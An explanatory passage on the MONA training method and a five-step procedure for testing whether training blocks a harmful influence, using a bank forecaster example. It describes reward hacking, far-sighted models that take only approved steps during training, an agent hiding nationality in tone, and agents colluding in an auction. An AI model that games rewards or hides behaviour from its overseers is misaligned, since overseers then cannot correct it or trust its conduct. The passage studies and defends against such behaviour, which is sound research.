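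The third objection is that a model may not be myopic even if its training is. According to *MONA*, Richard Ngo's 2020 post *Arguments Against Myopic Training* warns that a model may learn by itself to optimize over long periods. *MONA* also cites the post for the possibility that a model with a stable character will pursue reward hacks that training never encouraged. Language models learn to predict single tokens but write coherent paragraphs, which shows that one-step training can produce longer-term structure.

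*MONA* acknowledges that its method removes the incentive for multi-step hacks that reinforcement learning creates, but does not guarantee that the agent will avoid them. The best evidence for the method is the run in which the agent started with a hacking policy and unlearned it. Training could correct that policy because its steps earned less approval than the intended ones, so it could not correct a far-sighted model that took only approved steps during training.

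### A test procedure

The following procedure applies to any training setup meant to block an influence. The example is the bank forecaster from the earlier sections, whose forecast p leads to a failure with probability 0.1 + 0.6p.

1. State the blocked influence as a path from the learner's output to its score. For the forecaster, the path runs from the forecast through the depositors to the bank's fate. The word "myopic" is not specific enough, because it does not say whether the limit is a short horizon or a blocked path.

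2. Build a task where using the influence pays, and calculate how much. Here a false forecast of 0 lowers the expected loss from 0.1875 to 0.10. The learner must also be able to find the strategy. The MONA researchers built an auction game in which two agents could profit by taking turns to win at very low prices. Ordinary training never settled on this, so the game could not show whether MONA would have prevented it.

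3. Train with and without the block, keeping the rewards, the starting model and the random seeds the same. Compare behaviour instead of training scores, which favour the learner that uses the influence. The forecaster should settle at 0.25 with the block and at 0 without it. Measure the accidental rate too, like the 6% in the apple world. If 300 independent episodes show no case at all, the true rate is probably below about 1%.

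4. Vary the starting point, and include a learner that already uses the influence. With the block, a forecaster that starts at 0 should move back to 0.25. A language model's existing habits matter as well. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

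5. Repeat the comparison under an outer search that selects learners, settings or checkpoints by their live scores. Population-based training revealed hidden incentives this way in the unit tests by Krueger and colleagues. The MONA researchers plotted the best of three runs that started from the hacking policy, ranked by the reward that hacking raises, and all three runs behaved similarly. This is reassuring, but a search over three runs is very small.

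The step where the behaviour first appears helps locate the fault. If the learner uses the influence in step 3 despite the block, the block probably misses a path. If it uses the influence only when initialized to do so, training may have several stable outcomes or be too weak to remove the behaviour. If the behaviour appears only in step 5, the selection process is the likely cause, and changing the gradient will not fix it.
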